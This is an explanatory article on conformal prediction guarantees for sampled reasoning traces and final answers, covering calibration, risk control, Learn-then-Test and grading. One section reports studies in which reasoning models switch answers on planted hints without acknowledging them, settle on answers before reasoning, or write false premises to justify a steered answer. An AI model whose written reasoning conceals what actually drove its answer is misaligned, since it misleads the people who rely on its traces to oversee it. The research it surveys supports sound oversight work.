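# Conformal prediction guarantees for sampled reasoning traces and final answers

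## What a conformal guarantee says and how it is computed

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that attach an error rate to a predictive model's output. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed it from the late 1990s on. The user chooses a kind of error and a maximum rate for it, tests the model on a set of problems with known answers, and uses the results to set a threshold. On new problems from the same source, the error then occurs at most at the chosen rate. This guarantee requires no assumptions about how the model works or the shape of the data distribution (hence "distribution-free"), and it holds for small samples as well as large ones. Researchers have since applied these methods to language models, including reasoning models, which write out steps before giving an answer.

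### One problem, several answers

In one problem from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems, James has 30 fire, 20 grass and 40 water Pokémon cards. He loses 8 water cards and buys 14 grass cards. The task is to find the chance, to the nearest whole percent, that a random card is a water card. James now has 96 cards, and 32 of them are water cards, so the answer is 33.

*Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2026) includes a model's attempt at this problem. The attempt correctly counts 32 water cards, but then adds the 14 new cards to the original 90 without subtracting the 8 lost ones, which gives a total of 104 and a final answer of 31. A second attempt by the same model might well reach 33. A third might also reach 33, but by assuming that each type of card makes up a third of the collection because there are three types.

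Attempts differ because language models generate text by random sampling. A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a number z for every token in its vocabulary. The sampling software gives each token a probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is a setting called the temperature, and draws one at random. Suppose there are only two tokens, with z = 2 and z = 1. The software picks the first about 73% of the time at T = 1, about 88% of the time at T = 0.5, and almost always as T approaches 0. One different token early on can change the rest of the solution. The written steps are the reasoning trace. The final answer is the part that a grader can compare with an answer key, and as the third attempt shows, it can be right when the trace is not.

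A statistical method can bound how often a stated failure occurs over many problems of the same sort, but it cannot guarantee that a particular answer to the card problem is correct. The failure might be that a set of candidate answers leaves out the right one. *Quantifying and Understanding Uncertainty in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) sets a stricter standard. The output must include a correct answer with valid reasoning, so the "three types" attempt would not count. *Pause and Reflect* (Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) instead bounds the probability that a system answers and is wrong, and allows the system to abstain.

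### Calibration problems and exchangeability

All of these guarantees depend on a calibration set of n graded problems that the user holds out from training and uses only to set thresholds. They also depend on an assumption about how those problems relate to the next problem.

The guarantee assumes that the calibration problems and the new problem are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same under every reordering. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable. So are random draws without replacement from a fixed pool, which are not independent because an item drawn once cannot be drawn again. Exchangeability fails if something distinguishes the new problem from the calibration problems in advance. For example, the guarantee no longer applies if a user calibrates on school homework and then turns to olympiad questions.

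For reasoning models, the exchangeable unit is the whole problem together with its trace and grades. Steps within one trace may depend on each other in any way, as Cheung and colleagues note. This matters because each step of a calculation usually uses the one before it. Their exchangeability condition holds, for example, when the same model with the same prompting procedure answers problems drawn independently from one source, and graders apply one fixed protocol. Changing the model or temperature after calibration can break it.

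The guarantee also requires the user to choose a scoring method before looking at the calibration set. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives an exercise in which someone has two scoring models, picks whichever fits the calibration data better, and then calibrates on that same data. The data are still exchangeable, but the chosen score may fit the calibration problems better than it fits the next one, so the coverage bound no longer follows.

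### Split conformal prediction and the rank argument

Split conformal prediction, the basic method, is easiest to understand when there are only a few possible answers, as when a model assigns a probability to each of five options in a multiple-choice problem. The method needs a nonconformity score, which measures how badly a candidate answer fits the problem. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) begins with a score of one minus the model's probability for the answer, so a correct option with a probability of 0.7 scores 0.3.

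The procedure has three steps:

1. Compute the score of the correct answer on each of the n calibration problems.
2. Sort these scores and take the kth smallest as the threshold, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
3. For a new problem, score every option and return all those that score at or below the threshold.

With 99 calibration problems and α = 0.1, k is 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.85. On a new problem, the model gives the five options probabilities of 0.52, 0.23, 0.16, 0.06 and 0.03. The prediction set includes every option with a probability of at least 0.15, which here means the first three.

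If no two scores are equal, using the 90th smallest of the 99 calibration scores as the cutoff gives 90% coverage, meaning that the prediction set contains the correct answer with probability 90%. The correct answer to the new problem has a score too, although nobody knows it yet, which makes 100 scores in total. Exchangeability makes the unknown score equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The set contains the correct answer exactly when this score is at or below the cutoff, which means its rank is 90 or less, and the probability of that is 90/100.

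The same reasoning for any n gives a coverage of k/(n + 1). Rounding k up can only help, and it adds less than one rank, so without ties

1 − α ≤ coverage ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

With n = 100, for instance, k is 90.9 rounded up to 91, and the coverage is 91/101, or about 90.1%.

The n + 1 matters most in small samples. With ten calibration problems and α = 0.1, the formula sets the threshold at the 10th smallest score, and the new score falls at or below it with probability 10/11, about 91%. The 9th smallest score covers nine of the ten calibration problems, but the new score falls at or below it with probability only 9/11, about 82%. With fewer than nine problems, k exceeds n and no calibration score is high enough. The threshold is then infinite and the method returns every option, which satisfies the guarantee but gives no information about which answer is correct.

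When scores tie, the lower bound on coverage still holds but the upper bound does not. Angelopoulos and colleagues correct the upper bound by adding the probability that the new score equals one of the calibration scores. That probability can be large for sampled reasoning, because a score such as "the share of ten samples that disagree with this answer" takes at most eleven values. Coverage may then be well above the target, and the sets larger than necessary. Adding a tiny random number to each score removes the ties.

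The rank argument guarantees coverage even when the score is poor, but how useful the sets are depends entirely on the score. If the score is random noise, uniform between 0 and 1, the threshold is near 0.9 and each of the five options enters the set about 90% of the time. The sets still have 90% coverage, but they contain about 4.5 options on average.

The 90% is also a marginal guarantee, meaning that it averages over the random draw of both the calibration set and the new problem. It does not guarantee 90% coverage for the card problem or any other individual problem. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) warns that a marginal guarantee can hold even when coverage is too low on hard prompts, because excess coverage on easy prompts raises the average.

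### Conformal risk control

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends the method from controlling the probability of leaving out the right answer to controlling the expected value of any bounded loss that moves in one direction as the threshold moves. For reasoning models, the most common case is a loss of 0 or 1 that can only rise.

For example, suppose a system produces one answer per problem, along with a doubt score such as the share of repeated samples that disagree with it. The system returns the answer if the doubt score is at most λ and abstains otherwise. The loss is 1 if the system returns a wrong answer and 0 otherwise, including when it abstains. Raising λ releases more answers and never withdraws one, so the loss on any given problem never decreases as λ rises.

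The rule is to choose the largest λ for which

(1 + number of calibration failures at λ) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With n = 199 and α = 0.05, this requires 1 + failures to be at most 10, so it allows 9 failures. The user sorts the calibration problems that the system got wrong by doubt score, from lowest to highest, and sets λ just below the tenth score, which also excludes any problems tied with it. The probability that the system returns a wrong answer to a new problem is then at most 5%. If even the strictest λ on the list has too many failures, the system abstains on every problem, and its loss is zero.

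The proof uses the rank argument again, and Cheung and colleagues give a version for this kind of loss. Each problem has a tipping point, the value of λ at which it starts to fail (infinite if it never does). With the numbers above, at most 9 of the 199 calibration problems fail at the chosen λ. If the new problem also fails there, at most 10 of the 200 problems fail, so its tipping point is among the ten lowest. By exchangeability, the new problem is no more likely than any other to be in that group, so the probability that it fails is at most 10/200, or 5%. The 1 in the numerator counts the new problem as a failure, which is the worst case.

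For a general loss with maximum B, B replaces the 1 and the sum of the losses replaces the count of failures. If the loss falls as λ rises, the user looks for the smallest acceptable λ instead of the largest. Split conformal prediction is a special case, with a loss of 1 when the set misses the correct answer and 0 otherwise. For n = 99 and α = 0.1, the rule allows 9 misses, which leaves 90 scores at or below the threshold, so the threshold is again the 90th smallest score. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the rule is not wasteful, because the expected loss is at most 2B/(n + 1) below α for independent draws and non-negative losses without jumps at fixed thresholds.

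The guarantee depends on the one-way condition. Without it, the same paper proves, there are losses for which the rule gives an expected loss arbitrarily close to the maximum B, whatever α the user chose. This can happen because a loss that goes up and down offers many chances for some threshold to look good on the calibration set by luck. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows where the proof uses the condition. With a one-way loss, the threshold computed without the new problem is never more permissive than the one that would be computed with it. This is a form of stability, and the bound follows from it. A simple repair is to replace the loss at each λ with the worst loss at that λ or any more cautious one. This restores the guarantee, but it gives useful thresholds only when the original loss was nearly one-way.

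### Learn-then-Test

Reasoning systems often have several thresholds, such as one for the quality of a sample, another for its similarity to earlier samples, and a third for when to stop sampling. Such a system has no single direction in which it becomes more cautious. The loss may also rise and fall as a single threshold changes, for example when further samples turn a correct majority vote into a wrong one and back again.

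*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) handles this by testing each setting separately, without assuming that the error rate moves in one direction as the setting changes. The user fixes a finite list of settings before seeing the calibration data. For each setting, the null hypothesis is that its true error rate exceeds α. The user then computes a p-value from the calibration data, which is small when the data are strong evidence against that hypothesis. Settings with small enough p-values pass. If none passes, the system abstains or falls back on a trivially safe output.

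When each problem either fails or does not, the p-value is exact and simple:

p = P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ observed number of failures).

The p-value is the probability of seeing this few failures or fewer if the true rate were exactly α. A higher true rate would make such a low count even less likely, so the p-value is valid for the whole null hypothesis. Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023) use this p-value for sets of sampled text in *Conformal Language Modeling*, and *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) uses it for ordinary prediction sets.

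Suppose n = 500, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, where δ is the allowed chance that an unrepresentative calibration sample lets a setting pass when its true error rate is above α. For a single setting with a true error rate of 10%, the probability of 38 or fewer failures is 0.039, which is below δ, and the probability of 39 or fewer is 0.055, which is above it. The setting therefore passes with up to 38 failures, an observed error rate of 7.6%.

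Testing many settings at this level is risky because each test could produce a false pass. If 20 settings all had true error rates exactly at the limit, and the tests were independent with a false-pass probability of exactly 0.05, the chance that at least one would pass would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of settings, so each p-value must be at most 0.05/20 = 0.0025. At the limit, the probability of 31 or fewer failures is 0.0018 and the probability of 32 or fewer is 0.0030, so each setting may have at most 31. The chance of any false pass among the 20 tests is then at most 20 × 0.0025 = 0.05, whether or not the tests are independent.

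The binomial formula does not apply directly to losses that take values between 0 and 1. The simplest substitute, which is considerably weaker, is a p-value from Hoeffding's inequality, exp(−2n(α − r)²), where r is the observed average loss and lies below α. The following table compares what each rule allows in the same 500 problems and includes conformal risk control.

| Rule, with n = 500 and α = 0.1 | Failures allowed | Observed rate |
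| --- | --- | --- |
| Conformal risk control | 49 | 9.8% |
| Learn-then-Test, one setting, binomial p-value | 38 | 7.6% |
| Learn-then-Test, 20 settings, binomial with Bonferroni | 31 | 6.2% |
| Learn-then-Test, one setting, Hoeffding p-value | 22 | 4.4% |
| Learn-then-Test, 20 settings, Hoeffding with Bonferroni | 11 | 2.2% |

The binomial p-value is the one to use when grades are right or wrong. *Learn then Test* mostly uses a sharper hybrid, the Hoeffding-Bentkus p-value, which also works for losses between 0 and 1.

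Bonferroni is often stricter than necessary. In fixed-sequence testing, the user orders the settings in advance, usually from most to least cautious, tests each one at the full δ, and stops at the first that fails. Each of the 20 settings can then pass with up to 38 failures, as long as every setting before it passed. The probability that any bad setting passes is still at most δ, because a bad setting can pass only if the first bad one in the order does. The order must not depend on the calibration data. A poor order doesn't invalidate the guarantee, but it may stop the procedure at the first setting.

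The guarantee covers all the settings that pass, so the user may choose freely among them. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that the user may even choose by performance on the same calibration data, for instance by taking the setting with the smallest sets on average. The correction already accounts for this reuse of the data, which would ordinarily be a mistake.

### Averages over calibration sets, and guarantees with probability 1 − δ

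The table shows conformal risk control tolerating 49 failures where Learn-then-Test tolerates 38 at most. The gap exists because they bound different things.

Split conformal prediction and conformal risk control bound an average over calibration sets. If a hundred teams each draw their own 99 problems and compute their own threshold with α = 0.1, the average of their true coverage rates is at least 90%. But if the scores have no ties, a little under half of the teams will have a threshold with true coverage below 90%, by margins that shrink as the calibration set grows. These shortfalls don't violate the guarantee, because it doesn't apply to individual thresholds.

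Learn-then-Test guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, every setting that passes has a true error rate of at most α. If 100 teams each drew their own calibration set with δ = 0.05, on average at most five would end up with a setting whose error rate exceeds α. A company that calibrates once and then runs the system for a year is like one of these teams, so this is usually the guarantee it has in mind, even when its method only bounds the average error rate over calibration sets.

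Split conformal prediction can also give this kind of guarantee if it is run at a stricter level. Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to find that level from the Beta distribution of coverage across calibration sets. For n = 500, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the threshold moves from the 451st smallest score to the 462nd. That leaves 38 calibration scores above it, the same number that the binomial test allowed.

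A guarantee that holds on average requires only exchangeability, but one that holds with probability 1 − δ requires the problems to be independent draws from one distribution. The argument for the second guarantee relies on the calibration frequencies being close to the true ones, which exchangeability alone does not ensure.

### What generated text adds

The multiple-choice example scored every option, which is impossible for free text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴⁰ strings of 200 tokens, and a reasoning trace can be far longer. Because reasoning chains have the same problem, *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems* (2026) considers only parts of a response that the model has already generated.

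Quach and colleagues avoid having to list all possible outputs by using the settings under test to control a sampling procedure. The procedure draws responses from the model one by one, rejects those that look poor or repetitive, and stops when the set seems good enough. The loss for each calibration problem is 1 if no response in the final set is acceptable and 0 otherwise, so Learn-then-Test applies unchanged. However, the set can contain only responses the model wrote. If the model rarely solves a certain kind of problem in the K samples it may draw, no setting can add the missing answer to the set, and some values of α cannot be achieved.

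The other difficulty is deciding what counts as correct. In the rank argument, each problem had one right answer with one score. But "33", "33%" and "roughly one in three" may all be acceptable replies to the card problem, and an exact-match grader would reject two of them. Quach and colleagues therefore give each calibration problem an admission function, a rule that decides whether a generated response counts as correct, and the guarantee is about passing that rule. In their experiments, for example, an answer to a trivia question must match a reference answer after articles, capitals and punctuation are removed, while a summary of a news article must have a minimum word overlap with a human summary.

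Traces are harder to grade than answers because a problem can be solved correctly in many ways. MATH, a widely used set of mathematics problems, provides one official solution per problem. Someone solving the card problem might instead work out the new number of grass cards first, or subtract the 8 lost cards last. A rule that compared traces with the official solution would reject both, so an admission function for traces has to judge whether the steps are valid.

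## Choosing which error to limit: a wrong answer, a bad step, or either

A conformal guarantee limits the probability of one failure event, which the user defines before calibrating. The same output can pass under one definition and fail under another. For example, a set might contain two of the attempts at the Pokémon card problem, the one that reaches 31 and the one that reaches 33 through the "three types" assumption. This set passes if the user only wants a correct answer, but fails if the user also wants valid reasoning behind it.

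### Five failure events

In the table below, an attempt consists of a trace r and an answer ŷ. A(ŷ) = 1 means the answer is correct, V(r) = 1 means the trace is valid, and E = 1 marks a claim or step that contains an error. The target error rate α is 5%.

| Failure event | The loss is 1 when | What a 5% limit lets the user conclude | Labels needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missed answer | no attempt in the set has A(ŷ) = 1 | At least 95% of sets contain a correct answer | Answer key |
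| Missed supported answer | no attempt in the set has both A(ŷ) = 1 and V(r) = 1 | At least 95% of sets contain a correct answer with a valid trace | Answer key, and a validity grade for each trace that ends in a correct answer |
| False claim kept | some kept claim has E = 1 | At least 95% of edited responses contain no false claim | A grade for every claim |
| Error in the prefix | some step before the cut has E = 1 | At least 95% of retained beginnings contain no marked error | The position of the first error in each trace |
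| Lost correct answer | full reasoning gives a correct answer and the early answer is wrong | Stopping early lowers accuracy by at most 5 percentage points | Answer key, and the model's early and full-length answers |

A limit on missed supported answers also limits missed answers, because a set without a correct answer cannot contain a well-supported one. The reverse doesn't hold, as the card example shows.

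Adding attempts to a set can only reduce missed answers, while cutting a trace earlier can only reduce errors in the prefix. An empty prefix has no errors, so a 5% limit on prefix errors or false claims means little unless the user also knows how much text is kept.

In the card attempt that reaches 31, the first wrong step is the third, which gives the total of 104. The prefix event that Cheung and colleagues limit with their method, CROP, occurs if the retained beginning includes that step, regardless of any later errors.

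Stopping early is an error, relative to the same model's full reasoning, when it loses a correct answer that the full reasoning reaches. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) gives an example from Qwen3-32B. Darrell's and Allen's ages are in the ratio 7:11 and add up to 162, and the question asks for Allen's age in ten years, which is 109. The model's full reasoning took 1,060 tokens. When interrupted and asked for an answer, it gave 99 (Allen's present age) after 0 and 128 tokens, 112 after 256, 119 after 384, and 109 at every check from 512 on. A system that stops at 256 tokens gets the question wrong, while one that stops at 512 gets it right and saves about half the reasoning.

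Early stopping loses a question when it gives a wrong answer and full reasoning would have given a correct one. It sometimes gains a question that full reasoning would have gotten wrong. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey that also tested ten stopping methods, found that a correct intermediate answer can become incorrect with more reasoning. The drop in accuracy is the share of questions lost minus the share gained, so it cannot exceed the share lost. If full reasoning solves 80% of questions and early stopping loses 5% of all questions and gains 2%, accuracy falls to 77%.

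In that example, 23% of the returned answers are wrong, although the lost-correct rate is only 5%. The 5% is a share of all questions, so if full reasoning solved only half of them, a system within the limit could lose one in ten of the questions the model can solve. The limit also does not cover the trace, and the same survey found that some correct answers from early stopping lacked sufficient supporting reasoning.

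### Two kinds of dependence between steps

Dependence between the steps of one trace does not invalidate the guarantee if the whole problem is the exchangeable unit, but it does if the user counts steps as separate problems. Suppose a user has 200 calibration problems with ten steps each and runs the binomial test on all 2,000 steps with α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The test then allows up to 177 wrong steps. In the extreme case where each trace is wrong in all ten steps or in none, this allows up to 17 bad traces. A system with a true error rate of exactly 10% has a 28% chance of producing 17 or fewer bad traces and passing the test, well above the intended limit of 5%.

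Logical dependence between steps changes what "correct" means. In the card attempt, the step that converts 32/104 to 30.77% is arithmetically correct but uses a wrong total from an earlier step. A grader who takes the earlier steps as given would pass it, but one who checks whether the chance really is 30.77% would not. The user has to choose between these standards before grading starts.

Deleting a step can also leave later steps without support. Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, show a solution that finds an unknown coordinate by equating two expressions for the slope of a line. An earlier kind of filter that judges claims one at a time removed the step that derived the second expression but kept the step that used it, leaving a true equation that nothing in the text supported. Their standard, coherent factuality,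 requires each kept claim to follow from the question, accepted background knowledge and the claims kept before it.

A right answer may also follow from a wrong step. In a case from *LogiNumSynth* (2025), a set of synthetic reasoning problems, a model computed 26,047 where the correct value was 25,913. It then had to take the smaller of −69 and 88 times that number minus 96. The result is −69 with either value, so the attempt would get full marks if graded against an answer key.

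### Why separate guarantees combine badly

One way to certify a whole sequence is to certify each part of it. *Conformal Autoregressive Generation* (Deutschmann, Alberts and Rodríguez Martínez, 2023) does this with beam search, which extends several candidate outputs in parallel, one token at a time. At each position, the procedure keeps every candidate whose score passes that position's threshold.

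To set the thresholds, they discard the lowest-scoring share α of the calibration sequences at the first position, then the same share of the remainder at the second, and so on. With 999 sequences and α = 0.05, the first threshold removes 50 and the second removes 47, so coverage after two positions is 1 − 97/1000, or 90.3%. After L positions,

coverage ≥ (1 − α)^L.

If each of 20 steps has a 95% guarantee, the guarantee for the whole sequence is only 36%, because the correct sequence has to survive a separate cut at every position. This bound holds however the steps depend on each other.

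In the experiments, observed coverage was somewhat higher than the guarantee but fell as the guarantee fell. For additions of up to seven digits, with five positions at 95% each, the guarantee was 77.4% and observed coverage was 82.3%. For predicting the products of chemical reactions, with 50 positions at 99% each, the figures were 60.5% and 69.3%. Part of the gap arises because many sequences end before the last threshold applies.

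Stricter thresholds leave many more candidates. Raising the level for each position from 99% to 99.5% in the chemistry task increased the guarantee to 77.8%, but the average number of candidates rose from about 4 to 47. A reasoning trace of 5,000 tokens would need a level of about 99.998% per token for a 90% guarantee overall. At that level, the first threshold could not discard anything unless the user had more than 47,000 calibration sequences. The method also assumes that only one sequence is correct, which is reasonable for a sum but not for a reasoning trace.

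Separate guarantees for the answer and the trace give a weaker guarantee that both are right. Suppose a system returns one attempt per problem, with a correct answer on 92% of problems and a valid trace on 85%. Out of 100 problems, 8 have a wrong answer and 15 have an invalid trace. If all 8 wrong answers come with invalid traces, 85 problems have neither fault. If no problem has both faults, 23 have one or the other and 77 have neither. The share of problems with neither fault can therefore be anywhere from 77% to 85%. If 92% and 85% are guaranteed minimums, the guaranteed minimum for both together is 77%.

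Even the 77% lower bound can fail for sets, because a set can contain a correct answer and a valid trace without containing an attempt that has both. For example, one attempt might have the right answer but a bad trace, while another has only sound steps but reports the wrong quantity, such as 32 cards instead of 33%. Two separate guarantees about sets therefore do not guarantee that any set contains a correct, well-supported answer.

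A simple fix for a system that returns one attempt is to divide α between the two faults. A user who will accept a wrong answer, an invalid trace or both on at most 10% of problems can allow 5% for each fault, however the two are related. How conservative this is depends on how much the faults overlap. For the earlier system that abstains when its doubt score is too high, again with 199 calibration problems, conformal risk control at 5% allows 9 wrong answers and 9 invalid traces. The user adopts the stricter of the two thresholds. If the same 9 problems have both faults, the split allows only 9 failures, while calibrating directly on "wrong answer or invalid trace" at 10% would allow 19. If no problem has both faults, the split allows up to 18, almost as many as direct calibration.

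Limiting each fault separately with Learn-then-Test also requires dividing δ. With 500 problems, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a single test for either fault allows up to 38 problems with at least one fault, while splitting α and δ evenly between two tests allows up to 15 problems with each fault.

The evidence suggests that wrong answers and reasoning errors overlap heavily. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions to 79 difficult physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The final answer was correct in 154 solutions (65%), and 130 (55%) contained no reasoning error. Every solution with a wrong answer also contained a reasoning error, so 55% had neither fault. A user who knew only the two separate rates could have concluded only that this share was between 20% and 55%.

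Direct calibration is therefore usually the better choice, and *Quantifying and Understanding Uncertainty in Large Reasoning Models* uses it in its method, CoRAP. Splitting's one practical advantage is that the two kinds of label can come from different samples, so a user with thousands of answer keys but only a few hundred graded traces may still prefer it.

### What counts as a valid trace

A trace can be valid in three senses: each step is sound, the steps support the answer, or the text reflects the computation that produced the answer. The first two describe the written argument, and they give quite different error rates.

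Yeadon and colleagues labelled the first false step in each solution, and 24 of the 154 solutions with correct answers had one. In 8 of these, the error was in an exploratory branch or the model repaired it later. In 7 it concerned a side claim, and in another 7 it was a numerical or algebraic slip that did not affect the requested conclusion. Only 2 lacked a valid argument for the answer. In one of them, the model correctly answered that a mute on a violin's bridge lowers a certain resonance frequency, but it attributed this to the decrease in amplitude instead of the added mass.

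If these solutions were a calibration sample with one attempt per problem, the failure rate would be 35.0% for a wrong answer alone, 35.9% for a wrong or unsupported answer, and 45.1% for a wrong answer or any false step. For a user who only needs a supporting argument, a grader that marks every false step would raise the failure rate by about nine percentage points. These figures come from one subject and a small number of cases, and the lead author had to settle the label in 16 of the 24.

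*ReasoningFlow* (2026), which maps how the steps of a trace feed into one another, similarly found that about 89% of the erroneous steps it examined were not used in deriving the final answer. This figure barely changed between two annotator models, but one traced 7.0% of the errors through to a wrong answer and the other only 1.1%. The annotations were least consistent on whether an error affected the conclusion, which is often what users most want to know.

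Labels generally become less reliable as they become more detailed. In the physics study, a panel of physicists and a separate procedure based on language models agreed on whether the final answer was correct for 95.6% of the solutions both graded. They agreed on whether there was an error for 79.3%, and when both named a faulty step, they chose the same one only 51.4% of the time. A prefix guarantee depends on the position of the faulty step, so it relies on less reliable labels than an answer guarantee with the same α.

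Automatic checks catch only some bad steps. In *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, an arithmetic checker flagged slips in 0.6% to 14.3% of the correct answers from the five leading models. But only a reader can catch a response that misstates the rule it applies and still computes the right answer. CoRAP's experiments used an even looser test, which accepted any trace with enough word overlap with a reference solution. Passing that test doesn't show that the steps are sound or that they support the answer.

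### Whether the text reflects the computation

A trace can be correct at every step and still not show how the model reached its answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes a model that was asked which of five runners had the greatest average speed. After the first step, the model's probability for its eventual answer was already 0.97. It then took ten more steps, all arithmetically correct, to work out the speeds, and the probability never moved by more than 0.03. A grader would be right to pass every step, but the calculation seems to have had almost no effect on the model's choice of answer.

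One way to measure the mismatch is to plant a hint in the question and check whether the trace mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) did this with 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 multiple-choice questions. Each hint pointed to a wrong option, for example by attributing it to a Stanford professor. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted option, and a language-model judge found that the trace mentioned the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. Among hint types, it was lowest, at 35.5%, for hints that the model had chosen the option in an earlier conversation.

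These percentages depend a good deal on the method. A second classifier put the overall rate at 82.6% on the same cases. Earlier work from 2025 found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young found 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, probably in part because the new hints were more explicit. None of these figures measures how often traces omit something important on ordinary problems.

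Checking against an answer key would catch the switched answers in this experiment, since they were all wrong, but it would miss a hint that points to the right answer. In a study by Cornish and Rogers that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones across 445 logic puzzles.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to predict its final answer partway through a trace. They compared the probes with a second language model that read only the text. If the model reaches its answer through the written reasoning, both should improve at the same pace. For DeepSeek-R1, the average gap between their rates of improvement was 0.417 on MMLU, a test that relies mainly on recall, and only 0.012 on the much harder GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS 120B, the gaps were 0.435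 and 0.227. The text seems to follow the computation more closely when the model needs the steps to find the answer, though how closely varies by model.

Even when a model does need its early steps, the later ones may add nothing. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that models typically settle on a confident answer well before the reasoning ends, often in a single step. Stopping at that point shortened traces by up to 55% with negligible effect on performance. In some cases the model commits to an answer before it starts reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that probes could decode the final answer from activations before the trace began. Pushing the activations along the probes' direction changed the answer, and the model sometimes then wrote false premises to support the new one.

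Closer reading doesn't solve the problem. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured a step's importance by generating many continuations with and without it. In one geometry solution, two steps looked almost alike. The first, a suggestion to check the problem setup, left the probability of the model's final answer unchanged. The second, a suggestion to check the coordinates of one point, raised that probability from about 52% to 94%. Language models that judged importance from the text did poorly. Training a judge for the task helped considerably when the final answer was wrong but much less when it was right, which is the case that an answer check lets through.

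Correctness labels cannot establish this third kind of validity, because a grader sees only the problem, the written steps and the answer. Two models could write the same correct solution, one by working through the problem and the other by choosing the answer before writing the steps. Both solutions would get the same label, so no threshold calibrated on such labels could distinguish the models, even with more calibration problems or a stricter α.

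For many purposes this doesn't matter. Someone who wants a correct solution to the card problem can rely on a sound argument however the model found it. It matters when someone reads the trace to learn why the model gave an answer, such as to check whether something improper influenced it. That user would need labels from experiments on the model, such as whether it acknowledged a planted hint. One could in principle calibrate on these labels, but the guarantee would only cover new problems with hints planted in the same way.

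## Collecting, recording and grading the calibration problems

Once the user has chosen a failure event, the next job is to build the graded sample that sets the threshold. The order of the steps matters, because a choice made after seeing the grades can break the rank argument:

1. Draw problems at random from the expected use, for example from logged requests.
2. Fix the model version, prompt, temperature, token limit, number of samples K and scoring model, along with the grading rule, α, δ and the list of candidate thresholds.
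3. Run the system on every problem and store the results.
4. Grade them.
5. Compute the threshold.

Data for training the scoring model must come from a pool separate from the calibration problems. Dong and colleagues, for example, fitted their stopping rule on 500 other questions for most tasks. They also took their 101 candidate thresholds from that pool, so the calibration labels could not influence the rule or the candidate thresholds.

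A step verifier trained on the calibration problems may partly memorise them, and the threshold then comes out too low for new problems.

Both the model that writes the answers and the model that produces the scores have to stay fixed. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested filters that remove doubtful claims and concluded that switching the underlying model can break exchangeability even when the dataset stays the same.

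Every problem drawn must also stay in the sample. When Dong and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, 7.7% of the traces reached the token limit before finishing. Dropping such problems would make the sample easier than the real workload, as would dropping problems on which graders disagree. *OPV* (2025), which trains a model to check long solutions, kept an expert annotation only if all experts found the solution correct or at least two placed an error within two steps of each other. This rule is sensible for training data, but in a calibration set it would remove the problems that are hardest to judge, so counting disputed cases as failures is safer.

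The stored record should include every trace, answer, score and grade, along with the grader's version. A second grader can then check the same outputs without sampling them again.

### Why 200 problems with ten traces each are 200 units

Ten traces for one problem do not count as separate calibration problems, and neither do the steps of one trace. The traces share the problem's difficulty, its wording and any mistake in its answer key, so they tend to fail together. With ten traces for each of 200 problems, the sample size is 200, not 2,000.

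The extra traces still help a little. Suppose the failure rate is 10% and half of the variance in failures comes from differences between problems. With one trace from each of 200 problems, the estimated failure rate has a standard error of 2.1 percentage points. Ten traces per problem would reduce it to 1.6 points, while 2,000 problems with one trace each would reduce it to 0.7.

The user can validly use a problem's ten traces in two ways. If the system will return a set built from ten samples, the traces form one set with one loss. If it will return a single answer, the user can average the loss over the ten traces and give that average, a number between 0 and 1, to conformal risk control. The procedure then bounds the expected loss for one randomly sampled trace on a new problem.

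Variants of one problem raise the same issue. *VeRA* (2026), which generates new versions of mathematics problems from templates, found no errors in an expert audit of 209 variants. Variants from one template share the program that computes the answer, so they are not independent. Counting each of the 149 templates once gives a 95% upper bound of 2.0% on the error rate, compared with 1.4% if all 209 variants are treated as independent.

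### Graders and their errors

| Grader | What a pass establishes | Main cost | Typical error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact or symbolic matching | The answer equals the reference | An answer key | Rejects correct answers in another format |
| Unit tests | The program works on the tested cases | Writing good tests | Accepts programs that fail elsewhere |
| Formal proof checker | The proof establishes the formal statement | Translating the problem into a formal language | The statement differs from the problem |
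| Human step labels | A reader found no error | Expert time | Readers disagree |
| Automatically derived step labels | Continuations from this step reach the right answer | Many extra samples | Accepts errors that later steps repair |
| Language-model judge | The judge found no error | One or more model calls | Often accepts wrong work |
| Text overlap | The wording resembles a reference solution | A reference solution | No measured rate in the studies cited here |

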